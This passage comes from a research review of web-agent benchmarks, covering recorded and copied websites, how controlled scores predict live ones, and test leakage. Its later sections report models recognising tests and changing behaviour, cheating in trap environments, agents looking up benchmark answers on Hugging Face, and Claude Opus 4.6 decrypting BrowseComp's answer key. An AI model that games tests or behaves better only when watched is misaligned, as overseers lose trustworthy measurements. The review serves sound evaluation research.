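Other researchers can repeat a test only if they have access to the recording, and publishing it means distributing copies of other people's work. Chen and colleagues consider the legal and ethical risks of their collection minimal because every document came from the open web. This argument is weak because pages that anyone can read are often still under copyright. Benchmark makers could publish only the addresses and let each team download the pages, but link rot would then give later teams a different collection. They could also keep the recording on their own server and let outside agents query it, which would put fewer copies into circulation but make the test unusable if the server shut down.

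Privacy is a bigger problem for recordings made while logged in. The traffic can contain names, private messages and session tokens that may let someone else into the account. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026), a study of website traffic, omitted the contents of all responses, partly to avoid capturing users' data. It could do this because it needed only the headers, but a replay needs the contents. Recording with an invented user's account protects the person recording, but the pages may still show other people's posts, reviews or addresses.

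### When a recording gets old

Scores on an old recording can stay consistent long after the website has changed. An agent might do well on a 2023 recording of a shop's checkout and fail on the current one because the shop has added an identity check. The replay would not reveal this, but repeating the original calls on the live services, as Kamiński and colleagues do, can flag outdated tasks. Bosse and colleagues expect to make new collections periodically and rerun the whole benchmark.

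Even the old conditions are hard to preserve, because the stored page runs in a newer browser. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Chromium, the software behind Chrome. Before 2015, Chromium loaded scripts from insecure addresses on secure pages, but later versions block them, so a page recorded in 2010 may lose some of its functions today even though every file is intact. Running the page in the old browser isn't always possible, because current automation software may not work with it.

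A page's behavior can also depend on the time and on random numbers. A booking page recorded in March may grey out the recorded dates in December unless testers set the browser's clock to the day of the recording. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) attaches a "freeze record" to each run, which lists the versions of the tasks, environment, model, replay software and grading program, and states how the run handles random numbers. This record makes it easier to tell whether a changed score comes from the agent or from the software around it.

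Some tests require an outdated web. FutureSearch, the company behind Deep Research Bench, has a forecasting benchmark with 2,386 questions whose outcomes are already known. Agents research them in a frozen collection of web pages, because on the live web they could look up what happened.

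## Do scores in controlled environments predict scores on live websites?

Replicas, generated websites and recordings are useful only if results on them carry over to the live web. "Carry over" can mean three things:

- the same ranking: the agent that does better in the controlled environment also does better live
- the same success rate: an agent that completes 60% of tasks in one completes about 60% in the other
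- transfer of training: a model that practises in the controlled environment improves on live websites

Suppose two agents complete 80% and 70% of tasks on a replica of an online shop, but 55% and 45% on the live site. The replica ranks them correctly but overstates both scores by 25 percentage points, which is its simulation-to-reality gap. Its scores are enough to choose between the two agents, but not to decide whether to let either one order office supplies. Training on the replica might still improve both agents, even if its scores are inaccurate.

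### Different tasks, different scores

Differences in tasks can produce score gaps as large as those people often blame on the live web when they compare controlled and live benchmarks. *Fara-1.5* reports that an agent built on GPT-5 completed 90.6% of tasks on WebVoyager and 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web, both of which use live websites. On controlled sites, GPT-4o reached 42.8% on WebArena but at most 6.8% on *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark built on four of the same websites. If one benchmark in either pair had been live and the other controlled, the gap of 33 or 36 points would have looked like an effect of the environment.

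Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *INFINITEWEB* that the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 7.4% of the tasks on their generated websites and 24.5% of those in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop software. They conclude that their tasks are harder. That may be true, but faulty websites or overly strict checks would also lower the score.

To isolate the environment, researchers have to give the same agents the same tasks in both places.

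### Chores on real websites

WebChoreArena comes fairly close to testing whether scores in controlled environments predict scores on live websites. Its 532 tasks in controlled environments are tedious rather than obscure, such as adding up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum. Miyai and colleagues also wrote 70 chores for real websites and tested three models on both sets.

| Model | Controlled | Live | Difference |
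|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | −16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | −12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | +2.3 |

The three models rank in the same order in the controlled environment and on live websites, but three models can be ordered in only six ways, so a benchmark unrelated to live performance would match the live order one time in six. Ranking the models by release date would also give this order. The 70 live tasks are too few to separate the top two models, since GPT-5 completed 22 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 17, a lead of 7 percentage points with a margin of error of about 15. The live results show only that GPT-4o did much worse than the other two.

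The two stronger models each lost about a third of their controlled score. Blocked access could explain the drop, since Miyai and colleagues report that many sites blocked the agents, and scores would fall by about this much if blocking made a third of the live chores impossible. But they wrote the live chores separately, so these may have been harder. The agents also received tips for the controlled sites, such as where a shop lists past orders, which would be of little use elsewhere. GPT-4o completed four live chores where its controlled score would predict two or three, a gain too small to be meaningful.

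### The same sites, live and copied

*WebHarbor* has a closer match, because its copies of WebVoyager's 15 websites reuse that benchmark's tasks. It compares four agents.

| Agent | Copies | Live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 78.5% | 74.1% | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.4% | 66.4% | −10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.7% | 55.9% | −18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.8% | 52.6% | −10.2 |

All six pairs of agents ranked in the same order on the copies as on the live sites, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the copies hardly distinguish the top three agents. Qwen3-VL-235B leads GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites and by 1.7 on the copies. With 643 tasks, the margin of error for such a lead is about 5 points, so a second run on the copies could easily have reversed their order.

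Success rates on the copies and the live sites agree less closely than the rankings do. On average, the copies overstate live performance by almost 11 points. Subtracting this average from each score on the copies would predict the live results of the two Qwen models to within a point, but the prediction would be 8 points too high for GPT-5.1 and more than 6 points too low for Orchard-4B. A correction based on some agents may therefore fail for others.

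WebHarbor attributes the higher scores on the copies to the absence of content drift and access restrictions. Access restrictions probably don't explain the gap for Qwen3-VL-4B, because its live score matches one that WebHarbor elsewhere credits to another team and lists among results that exclude runs stopped by obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Drift doesn't explain every agent's gap either. WebHarbor counts 22% of WebVoyager's tasks as outdated. If Orchard-4B had failed all of these, it would have needed to complete 95% of the rest to score 74.1% on the live sites, but it completed only 78.5% of tasks on the copies. Its live test probably used updated tasks. The two columns may therefore differ in date, task wording and test software as well as in websites.

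Bosse and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison for research tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.92 between scores on the live web and scores on a stored version of it. But their agents only had to search and read, so we can infer little from this result about tasks that involve shopping carts or booking forms.

### When the order changes

Other results in WebHarbor, covering four versions of one small model, are less encouraging for controlled testing. The first version is the untrained base, and the second was trained on examples of successful runs. The other two started from the second and were trained further with reinforcement learning, one (OpenWebRL-4B) on 704 live websites and the other (WebHarbor-4B) on WebHarbor's copies.

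| Version | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebHarbor test set | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| Trained on examples | 60.2% | 47.0% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Then practised on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 19.7% | 20.4% |
| Then practised on copies | 81.2% | 70.4% | 30.0% | 28.8% |

Training on live sites raised the two live scores by 14 and 20 points and lowered the two controlled scores by 9 and 6. The drop on WebArena is within the margin of error for the 226 tasks used, but the drop on WebHarbor's test set is not. A team that tested only in controlled environments would have concluded that the training hurt performance.

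This doesn't prove that the copies are unrealistic, because the tasks differ again. Many tasks in WebHarbor and WebArena involve logging in or changing stored data, whereas the two live benchmarks consist mostly of lookups. Live practice may have made the model better at lookups and worse at everything else. In that case, the live benchmarks would be a misleading test of an assistant that has to manage accounts.

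WebHarbor isolates the effect of one part of the environment, the login step. WebArena normally logs the agent in before a task begins. With this turned off and the password in the instruction, the three trained versions scored 2.7 to 4.9 points lower. The tasks and websites stayed the same, so the login step probably caused most of the drop.

Kar and colleagues tested six models on 500 tasks from generated websites and on three live benchmarks. Of the 15 pairs of models, 14 had the same order on the generated sites as on each live benchmark, and the two models in the remaining pair were almost tied. The six models were three sizes of Qwen3-VL before and after the same training. Since larger models usually beat smaller ones and training usually improves scores, much of this agreement would be expected. A harder test would use models of similar ability from different developers.

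Success rates were much lower on the live benchmarks than on the generated sites. The weakest model averaged 8% on the live benchmarks and 30% on the generated sites, and the strongest averaged 36% and 71%. Live success rates were between about a quarter and a half of the generated-site rates, and this fraction tended to be higher for stronger models.

The ranking of methods can also change because one does unexpectedly badly on generated sites. *BaRA* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) compared four ways of collecting pages and media on 50 generated websites and 50 real ones. One measure was the share of the web addresses reported by an agent that open. SeeAct, an agent that works from screenshots, scored 46% on the generated sites and 98% on the real ones. Browser Use scored about 95% and 94%, so SeeAct overtook it on the real sites. But if every website counts equally instead of every address, Browser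 Use stays ahead on the real sites, with 93.4% to SeeAct's 92.1%.

Agents using Gemini 3 Flash produced these results. When Lee and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1 mini on the same generated sites, SeeAct scored over 99% and Browser Use 46%. Changing the model moved SeeAct's score as much as changing the websites had. SeeAct's 46% with Gemini 3 Flash therefore looks more like the result of a bad combination of model, software and website than a general effect of generated sites.

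### Does practice on copies help on live sites?

The evidence for transfer of training is stronger, because several teams have trained models on controlled websites and then tested them on live ones.

Microsoft's *Fara-1.5* team built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, had an agent based on GPT-5.4 complete tasks there, and trained a smaller model on the successful runs. Kar and colleagues used reinforcement learning on generated websites. Zhang and colleagues did the same with 600 tasks on the websites from *INFINITEWEB*, giving the model partial credit for intermediate steps. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent rebuild websites from screenshots. Each site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. Their models attempted tasks on 97 of these copies and learned from the runs that passed an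 automatic check.

| Training environment | Live test | Before or without | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas of four sites (*Fara-1.5*) | The same four sites in WebVoyager | 73.4% | 83.4% |
| Generated sites (Kar and colleagues) | Average of three benchmarks | 24.8% | 35.6% |
| Generated sites (*INFINITEWEB*) | Online-Mind2Web | 23.0% | 28.7% |
| Recreated sites (Chae and colleagues), Qwen3-4B | 220 Online-Mind2Web tasks | 13.2% | 20.5% |
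| Recreated sites (Chae and colleagues), Llama 3.2 3B | 220 Online-Mind2Web tasks | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| Copies of 123 sites (*WebHarbor*) | Online-Mind2Web | 47.0% | 70.4% |

All the scores rose, but the comparisons measure different things. In *Fara-1.5*, the model that scored 73.4% was trained on only a small amount of data, all from unrelated websites. The other model was trained on more data, including practice on copies of the test sites. The 10-point gain shows that the extra practice helped, but not that it helped as much as the same amount of practice on the real sites would have. The gain is also only slightly larger than the margin of error, which is about 9 points if the four sites have about 170 tasks in total.

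Chae and colleagues avoided this overlap by excluding their test websites from training. But the Llama model gained almost as much, 12.7 points, from a collection of existing web-agent data. They suspect this collection overlaps with the test, which would make the comparison unfair to their method.

Some of the 10.8-point gain in Kar and colleagues' work may come from training on runs from live websites. Before their model practiced on generated sites, it learned from 51,700 successful runs by a larger model, apparently on live websites. They report that the practice on generated sites added more than this first stage did.

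WebHarbor has the most informative design, because OpenWebRL-4B and WebHarbor-4B started from the same model and used the same training method. OpenWebRL-4B was trained on about 2,100 tasks on live sites, and WebHarbor-4B on about 2,300 tasks on copies. WebHarbor-4B scored higher on both live benchmarks, by 7.1 and 3.4 points. However, the scores for OpenWebRL-4B come from its developers' own tests, and live scores can differ by this much between testers. The safer conclusion is that copies were about as good as live sites for training this model.

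### Why good practice can be a bad test

Training on a copy of a website can improve an agent's live performance even if the copy's scores don't predict live scores well. Training helps if the copy rewards enough behaviour that also works on the live site. For the scores to show which agents would do better on the live site, the copy's errors must also affect all agents in roughly the same way.

*INFINITEWEB* reports that training on generated websites raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score by 5.7 points on live websites and by 6.9 points on OSWorld's desktop software. In one desktop task, the agent had to change the language of the code editor VS Code to Arabic. Before the training, it paged through part of the language list, decided Arabic was missing and gave up after five steps. After the training, it typed "Arabic" into the search box, scrolled, tried again and found it. Zhang and colleagues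 conclude that the training taught the agent to persist, finish tasks and avoid loops. These habits are useful almost anywhere, so training on a generated bookshop can improve an agent's use of a code editor even though the bookshop would be a poor test of that skill.

Kar and colleagues compared training a model on generated websites with training it on recordings of real ones. The generated sites led to better results on two of the three live benchmarks, including Online-Mind2Web (39.2% against 35.3%), and slightly worse results on the third, which is about shopping. The generated sites probably helped more because they can store a basket or a changed profile, which lets the model practise more. Better training results therefore don't necessarily mean that the generated sites are more realistic than the recordings.

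Scoring errors also do less damage in training than in testing. When human reviewers examined a sample of the tasks from Chae and colleagues, they found the automatic check correct in only 76% of cases. Suppose it misjudges 24% of successes and 24% of failures, and a model completes 20% of its tasks. Out of 1,000 runs, the check would pass 152 real successes and 192 failures. Successes would make up 44% of the runs that passed, compared with 20% of all runs, so the model would still learn from a better selection. If the same check were used for testing, this model would score 34.4% and a model that really completes 80% of its tasks would score 65.6%, so a true gap of 60 points would shrink to 31. Chae and colleagues trace most of the errors to resets that filled the database with different data, and they say rerunning the checking programs fixes this.

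Training an agent in an environment can also make that environment a less reliable test. Fara-7B, which was trained only on the open web, completed 18.8% of the tasks in six controlled environments that Microsoft built for email, calendars and other services. Its successor, Fara1.5-9B, which had trained in those environments, completed 71.8% of held-out tasks there. On WebVoyager, the two scored 73.5% and 86.6%. Fara1.5-9B's lead in the controlled environments was 53 points, four times its lead on WebVoyager, partly because it was already familiar with the six applications.

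### Simulated users

In some tasks, the agent has to ask the user a question, such as which date suits them or whether it may pay, but a benchmark with a fixed instruction has no user to answer. In its live tests, *Fara-1.5* sent the same reply to every question, telling the agent to continue without making things up or taking an irreversible step. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent asks good questions.

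Other benchmarks have a language model play the user, which adds another gap between simulation and reality. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri et al., 2026) compared simulated customers with human participants from four countries on customer-service tasks for an online shop. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. With simulated customers, agents' scores were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones. Because the errors go in both directions, no single correction can fix them, and a perfect copy of the shop's website would not remove them.

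### What robotics does differently

Robotics researchers have long had to ask whether success in a simulator predicts success on a physical robot. Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller for websites, provided that the copy reproduces a site's functions faithfully. This is plausible, since a copied website doesn't have to reproduce physical properties such as weight and friction. But their preceding experiment used WebArena in place of real websites, so it measured the gap between two controlled environments.

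The methods of robotics are still useful here, because its researchers run the same control program in both settings and publish the agreement. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) reports the correlation between the two sets of scores and a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. For two agents i and j with live scores R, the violation is

v_ij = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator reverses their order, and 0 otherwise

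The measure averages each agent's largest violation across all agents. It therefore penalizes serious swaps but ignores those between nearly equal agents.

Mean maximum rank violation distinguishes two of the results above that a count of reversed pairs would treat as equally bad. Compared with Online-Mind2Web, the generated sites of Kar and colleagues reversed one pair of models, and WebArena reversed one pair among four versions of the same model. The first pair was 0.9 points apart on the live web, which gives a mean maximum rank violation of 0.3 points. The second pair was 20 points apart, which gives a violation of 10 points.

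Simulated runs can also make a small live test more precise. Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a robot on a few tasks in both settings and on many more in the simulator alone. The paired runs show how far the simulator is off, and the researchers use them to correct the larger set. This saved them 20 to 25% of the trials on real hardware. For a web agent with a live success rate p, n paired tasks and a very large number of additional runs on the copy, the 95% margin of error is approximately

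1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ²) ÷ n)

Here ρ is the correlation across tasks between the agent's results on the copy and on the live site. With 100 live tasks and a success rate of 60%, the margin of error is 9.6 points using the live results alone. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 5.8 points, which would otherwise take almost 180 more live tasks. A correlation of 0.3 reduces it only to 9.2 points, even with thousands of runs on the copy, and this small gain can vanish because researchers have to estimate the correlation from the same few pairs of results.

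This correlation is different from the one between rankings. A copy could rank 20 agents in the same order as the live site even if each agent failed on different tasks in the two environments. Such a copy would help someone choose an agent, but not estimate its live success rate or find which tasks it fails on the live site.

### A decisive study

A study that settled the question would start with about 300 matched tasks on 60 websites. Researchers would build or update a copy of each site shortly before the test, so that the live site and its copy offered the same products and dates. The tasks would include logins, form-filling and purchases as well as lookups. On the live sites, the agents would have to stop before the final request, as they do in ClawBench, and they would stop at the same point on the copies.

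The study would need many agents, including several of similar ability from different developers. With 10 agents, an observed rank correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value between about 0.3 and 0.95. With 20, the range narrows to about 0.54 to 0.92. Each agent would attempt the live and copied versions of a task on the same day, in random order, with the same browser, step limit and instructions. Judges would apply the same written criteria to both, preferably without knowing which version they were judging.

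The researchers would also have to run every live task twice, because two live runs of the same agents won't agree perfectly, and their correlation is the standard for judging the copies. If the two live rankings correlate at 0.9, a copy whose ranking correlates with the live ones at 0.88 is nearly as good as could be expected. The same 0.88 would be a weaker result if the live rankings correlated at 0.99.

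Researchers should count blocked runs separately, as in any live test. They should also start with twice as many tasks as they need, because in one of WebHarbor's analyses, only 139 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks gave valid runs for all three agents compared.

Finally, they would report both ranking and calibration, using rank correlation and mean maximum rank violation for ranking, and the average gap and its spread across agents for calibration. If the copies overstated every agent's score by 10 to 12 points, users could subtract 11 to get a fair estimate of live performance. If the gap ranged from 4 to 19 points, as it does in WebHarbor's comparison, no single correction would work for every agent, even if the ranking were perfect.

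With 20 agents, 300 tasks, and two runs in each setting, the study would involve 24,000 runs. Kapoor and colleagues made almost as many for about $40,000, so a well-funded team could afford it. However, building 60 faithful copies and paying human judges would probably cost more than the runs.

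## Does the test setting give itself or its answers away?

Even a perfectly matched study of copied and live sites could mislead if agents noticed which sites were copies and behaved differently on them. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Tests on the open web have a different weakness, because some pages contain the benchmark's questions and answers.

### What looks artificial

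The simplest clues that an environment is fabricated are placeholders, such as a customer called John Doe, an email address ending in example.com, or a made-up URL on an unfamiliar domain. Thin websites are another clue, like the generated wedding site where four of the five venues had no page of their own. Generated data can also be implausible in ways an agent would notice only after reading a lot of it.

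*Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) presents software that invents the records of whole companies. To measure the effect of making the records more realistic, the researchers generated 23 companies twice, with the same specifications and random seeds but different realism settings. The table shows what changed.

| Feature | Older, artificial-looking records | Revised records |
|---|---|---|
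| Quantities | Uniform or fixed numbers of records | Uneven numbers |
| Fields | Values chosen independently of each other | Related values |
| Times | Simple patterns | Local business calendars, with causes before effects |
| Text | A few repeated templates | Varied wording |
| Customers | No shared history | The same history across several systems |

Some of these signs are easy to count. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) measures repetitive writing partly by how many descriptions start with the same word. It also tracks missing values, because complete patient records aren't necessarily realistic.

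Real data can look odd too. *SenWorld* (2026) compares generated phone data with data from real users. The real text messages were about twice as long as the generated ones, and the invented users wrote far more notes. But the generated timestamps were spread plausibly over the day, while some of the real ones had strange patterns, apparently because of how the data was recorded. Removing every oddity from a benchmark's data may therefore make it less realistic.

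### Testing the disguise

Kłeczek and colleagues revise AvalancheBench's generated text, images and documents until experts can hardly tell them from human-made ones when shown the two in pairs. The strength of this check depends on the number of pairs. With 50 pairs, guessing would usually give between 18 and 32 correct answers. An expert who can pick out the generated item in 60% of pairs would get about 30 right, which is within that range. The test would need about 190 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that expert's ability.

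An agent also sees many items, not just one. A model that correctly judges whether a single review is generated only 55% of the time would be right about 98% of the time if it judged 400 reviews from the same source independently and took the majority answer. Some clues appear only across many items. For example, the customers of AvalancheBench's fictional clothing brand all belong to one of five groups, defined by golf, fishing, martial arts, rucking and sailing, and finding these groups is part of the agent's task. A stricter check would show experts and models a whole generated dataset next to a real one.

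### How often models recognise tests

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a model judge read the tested model's written reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) instructs its judge to count even hedged remarks such as "this might be a test", as well as mentions of a sandbox or simulated environment, and to give higher scores for more confident remarks. This method misses any suspicion that the tested model doesn't write down.

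Models have quickly become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognised alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, and correctly identified their purpose. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

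Anthropic also looks for awareness inside the model. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. The results appear in cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

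| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These audits often put the model in unusual situations, so the figures don't show how often it would recognise an ordinary shopping task as a test. They would also be more informative alongside the share of real sessions in which the model suspects a test. A model that suspects a test in 43% of audits and 40% of real sessions can hardly tell them apart. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

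Counts of remarks in which a model suspects a test can rise for superficial reasons. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of an earlier system card, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic attributed mainly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them. Clear cases of awareness came mostly from the most extreme scenarios.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

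Recognising a test of skill usually does little to help an agent pass it. An agent that can't operate a date picker won't learn how by realising that the hotel it is booking is made up. It may change how hard it tries or look for the answer key, but its ability still limits its score.

A safety test measures what an agent chooses to do, and the choice may depend on whether the consequences seem real. An agent might pay without permission in a shop it believes to be fake and ask first in a real one. It might also behave carefully only because it thinks someone is watching. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of runs that it believes are real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the test runs, the measured rate will be

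0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%

The test would then understate the real rate by almost a third, provided that the agent takes all real work for real.

The largest comparison with real use found an error in the other direction, with tests making models look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. In both, agents working on long tasks met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models gave good responses less often in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of the test's purpose.

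The tests may have contained harder decisions, since "comparable" situations are not identical, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling them that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Their success rates rose substantially when they were told the correct objective and fell when they were told a wrong one. This suggests that an agent may bypass a restriction in a test because it takes it for a puzzle, even though it would respect the same restriction in real use.

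A small experiment seems to contradict this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. But the line also hints at the objective, because an agent that knows its behaviour is being tested can guess that cheating will count against it, so the two results may agree.

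peralice calls the findings tentative, and the test with the added line used only one environment. A second observation points the same way, though. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments designed as traps, but it did exploit a flaw in an ordinary programming task whose makers hadn't intended one. Traps may be easier to recognise than accidents, in which case a good record on traps says little about everyday work.

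Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested instead of adding a hint. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which Anthropic inhibited one of a model's internal representations of testing. The model then remarked on tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so the interference itself probably didn't cause the increase. This pattern worries safety researchers because it means the normal test had made the model look better than it was.

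### When the web supplies the answers

An agent on the open web may find the benchmark itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) describe searches that return clues to the answer from the test set, and distinguish this from the older problem of models learning test answers in training. The answers are on the web because benchmark makers publish their questions and answers for others to use, and anyone can copy the files or discuss them in a paper or blog post.

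Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, instead of doing the task. In eight AssistantBench cases, an agent found the reference answer there or in a research paper. The success rate doesn't reveal this, because a copied answer scores the same as one the agent worked out. Kapoor and colleagues found the cases by having a language model search the logs for shortcuts, then checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand. That check can catch false alarms but not missed cases, so there may have been more than eight.

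Because AssistantBench's answers stay the same over time, a leaked one never goes out of date.

#### How much scores rise

Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity on three sets of knowledge questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the agents retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the test for about 3.4% of questions. One agent detected that its own calculation disagreed with the copy but still gave the copied answer. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by roughly 15 percentage points. Over the whole test, this lowered accuracy by only about half a point (0.034 × 15).

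In another trial, Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on two of the three benchmarks fell below those with normal search but stayed well above those without search. Some of the drop may come from losing access to leaked copies on sites other than Hugging Face, but the limit also removes newer, legitimate pages.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separate three levels of leakage. In the mildest, a search result points to a benchmark or exam site. In the second, a page contains the question's text or source but no answer, and in the most serious, a page contains both the question and the answer. They ran the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. The last column of the table, calculated from their published counts, excludes every question for which the agent found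 the answer.

| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | With search, leaked questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | about 85% |
| MMLU (medical) | 42 of 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (part) | 3 of 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 23.3% |
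| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% |

Even on MedMCQA, where almost a quarter of the answers leaked, most of the benefit of searching remains after removing the affected questions. The comparison is rough, because those questions may have been easier or harder than the rest. The automatic detector also missed some leaks, finding 83% of them on Medbullets, where people checked its results.

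Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. That figure matches the difference between the agent's full score on Humanity's Last Exam and its 20.8% on the 77 questions with no sign of leakage. But the mildest kind of leakage didn't consistently help the agent, so much of this difference may come from the choice of questions. Removing only the three questions with leaked answers lowers the score by 1.5 points.

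Frequent leakage doesn't necessarily raise scores much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so leaked answers had little room to improve its score. On a harder test, the same leakage could raise scores far more.

#### Recognising the test and finding the key

In one case, a test gave away both itself and its answers. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and its makers encrypted the published answers to keep search agents from reading them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model first searched normally, then became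 suspicious of the question's unusual structure, worked out which benchmark it came from, and found what it needed in public files.

This was rare. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, a summary of the findings, reports two such cases and nine of ordinary leakage when several agents worked together. One of the two used 40.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Unintended solutions made up 0.87% of the results with several agents and 0.24% with one. The rate was presumably higher with several agents because more searching gives more chances to find a leak.

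Anthropic later corrected the scores in the system card. Opus 4.6 went from 83.97% to 83.73% with one agent and from 86.81% to 86.57% with several. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 74.72% to 74.01% with one agent and from 82.62% to 82.07% with several. All four corrections are smaller than the margin of error, which is about 2 points for a test of this size.

The corrections for single agents may be too large, because Anthropic marked the affected answers wrong without rerunning the questions. It did rerun the affected questions for the teams of agents, with the leaked pages blocked. Opus 4.6 still got 8 of 11 right and Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of 11, so an agent that finds a leaked answer could often have answered correctly without it.

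### Remedies for leaked answers

No remedy stops every leak without removing something useful from the test.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of websites | Access to known copies | Misses unknown copies and may block useful pages |
| Date limit on searches | Access to copies made after the benchmark's release | Also removes honest new pages, and some pages have no reliable date |
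| Private test set | Publication of the answers | Outsiders can't check the questions or repeat the test |
| Fresh questions | Use of old copies | Writers must keep producing them, and scores from different rounds are harder to compare |
| Closed document collection | Access to anything outside it | The agent no longer has to search the open web |

Blocklists are the easiest option, but they need regular updates because, as Han and colleagues point out, anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload it elsewhere. A blocklist also has to suit the search tool. Wang and colleagues found no leaked MedQA answers with Valyu, an agent that appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Blocking PubMed would stop this, but a doctor who asked one of these questions would want the agent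 to find that article. What counts as a leak therefore depends on whether the benchmark tests reasoning or research.

Private questions can leak when agents search for them. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* mentions online shops that turn search queries into permanent pages, which later agents can find. New questions have no such traces until agents search for them.

Closed collections, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, offer the strongest protection because their makers can inspect every document. But they take the most work to build, and a narrow collection may look like a test.

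Whichever remedy the makers choose, they can check the logs afterwards. *Agent2World* (2025) compared everything its search agent had retrieved with the reference solutions and found no shared run of ten words or symbols. This check is simple to repeat, but it misses answers that are reworded or too short to reach ten words, such as a date. It also needs complete logs, and Wang and colleagues complain that commercial research agents show only a summary and a list of addresses. Outside testers may therefore have to rely on the word of the agent's developer, who can run the check easily.

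### A real website with a suspicious task

A live website removes the clues that come from fake pages, but the task can still reveal that it is a test. On BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 was searching the real web when the wording of the question led it to suspect a test. Few people ask for one obscure fact through a chain of unrelated conditions without saying why they need it. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents recognised a well-known public benchmark during a real incident.

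ClawBench's tasks are more ordinary, but its agents work in an empty browser for a user with a new email account and no history. That might make an agent suspect a test even on the real Instacart. Benchmarks that do more to prevent harm tend to add more of these clues, such as a card that can't pay or a request that never reaches the shop.

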